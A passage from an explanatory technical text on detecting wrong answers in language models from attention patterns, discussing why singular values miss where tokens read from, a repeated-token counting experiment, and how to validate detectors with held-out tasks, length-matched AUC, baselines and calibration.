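The largest gain comes from only 254 problems. The p-values are probably too small, because their calculation assumes that repeated cross-validation folds are independent, but the folds reuse the same problems. High maximum entropy predicted failure, but longer answers have more chances to reach a high maximum, and More and Pawar do not control for length.

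### Singular values ignore where a token reads from

Transposing a matrix reverses who reads from whom but leaves its singular values unchanged. In a model without a causal mask, a spectrum therefore cannot show whether one token sends information to many others or collects it from them. A causal mask settles the direction in time, but the spectrum still does not show which earlier token a head reads from:

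```
token 3 reads token 1:      token 3 reads token 2:

1  0  0                     1  0  0
0  1  0                     0  1  0
1  0  0                     0  1  0
```

Both matrices have singular values of 1.41, 1 and 0, so the two heads have the same rank. If token 1 holds the right date and token 2 a wrong one, the heads copy different answers, but neither rank nor row entropy distinguishes them.

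A measure of where attention falls might predict wrong answers better than a measure of how widely it spreads. Lookback Lens compares the attention on the prompt with the attention on the model's own earlier output. In tests by Ostmeier and colleagues, its untrained version beat attention entropy on TriviaQA (0.719 against 0.693) and on the fact-checking dataset FEVER (0.645 against 0.632). On mathematics it scored only 0.376, so its relationship to wrong answers reversed. The location of attention carries information that its spread does not, but which location is informative depends on the task.

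### Miscounting without collapsed attention

Some errors may not affect attention at all. Venkatesh (2026), in *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs*, asked five models how many times "apple" appears in a list of ten apples. Three of them failed. Venkatesh measured the entropy of the last token's attention over the list, which can be at most 2.30 for ten tokens:

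| Model | Answer | Attention entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 8 | 2.17 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 14 | 2.14 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 8 | 2.05 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 10 | 2.04 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 10 | 2.13 |

Attention was close to uniform in every model and no more concentrated in those that failed. The paper argues from a different comparison, between a list of ten apples and a list with one banana among nine apples, where entropy was also similar. All five models miscounted the second list, so that comparison cannot separate success from failure. Entropy also describes only one row of A, so the experiment does not rule out a difference in rank.

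The error seems to arise later in the network. In layer 14 of Llama-3.2-1B, Venkatesh found that the most likely decoded number was 12 before and after attention, but 8 after the MLP. Removing the output of the responsible MLP changed the wrong answer.

A linear probe could also recover the correct count from the residual stream almost perfectly, which Venkatesh takes as proof that the model represents the answer internally. This proof is incomplete because longer lists make longer prompts, so the probe may have detected prompt length instead. The MLP result still shows the limit of attention-based detectors. If a late MLP introduces the error, the attention matrices before it can look the same as they would for a right answer.

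### Validating a detector

Whole tasks should be held out for testing, because a random split of one dataset tests only whether a detector works on more questions of the same kind. When Ostmeier and colleagues trained detectors on one dataset and tested them on another, the attention-entropy detector's AUC fell by 0.131, leaving it no better than the untrained average. The AUC of a detector trained on hidden states fell by 0.299. The layer, heads, window and direction of the score need to be fixed before the held-out task is scored, since choosing the best of them afterwards is a form of training on the test data.

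The next step is to match answers by length. This version of AUC compares a wrong answer only with right answers of similar length from the same task:

```
pairs = all (wrong, right) pairs from the same task
        whose lengths differ by less than 10%

matched AUC = share of pairs in which the wrong answer
              has the higher score (a tie counts as half)
```

A score that merely tracks length will fall to about 0.5. For attention matrices, the prompt lengths should match too.

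**Rank should be tested against simple baselines.** A rank measure can have a high AUC and still add nothing to simpler measures. A fair test first fits a model that predicts wrong answers from answer length, average token probability, token entropy and attention entropy, then adds rank and measures the improvement on held-out tasks. Resampling the questions gives a confidence interval for that improvement. None of these studies runs the full test. SAUQ comes closest, and its result suggests a modest benefit on long news articles in one model. When several answers are sampled per question, the baseline should also include semantic entropy, which effective rank barely improves on.

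AUC also doesn't measure calibration, which is whether stated probabilities match actual frequencies. When a calibrated detector gives answers a 20% chance of being wrong, about 20% of them are wrong. Converting an effective rank into a probability requires labelled answers that are not part of the test. Expected calibration error is the average gap between predicted and actual frequencies. For van Dijk's detector, it was 0.04 to 0.10 on three datasets but 0.20 to 0.22 on TruthfulQA, even though the AUC there was about 0.9.

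A warning's usefulness also depends on how often the model is wrong. A detector with an AUC of 0.77 might catch 70% of wrong answers while flagging 30% of right ones. If 100 of 1,000 answers are wrong, the detector raises 340 warnings, of which 70 are correct. If 500 are wrong, it raises 500 warnings, of which 350 are correct. The threshold therefore has to suit the error rate the model will have in use.
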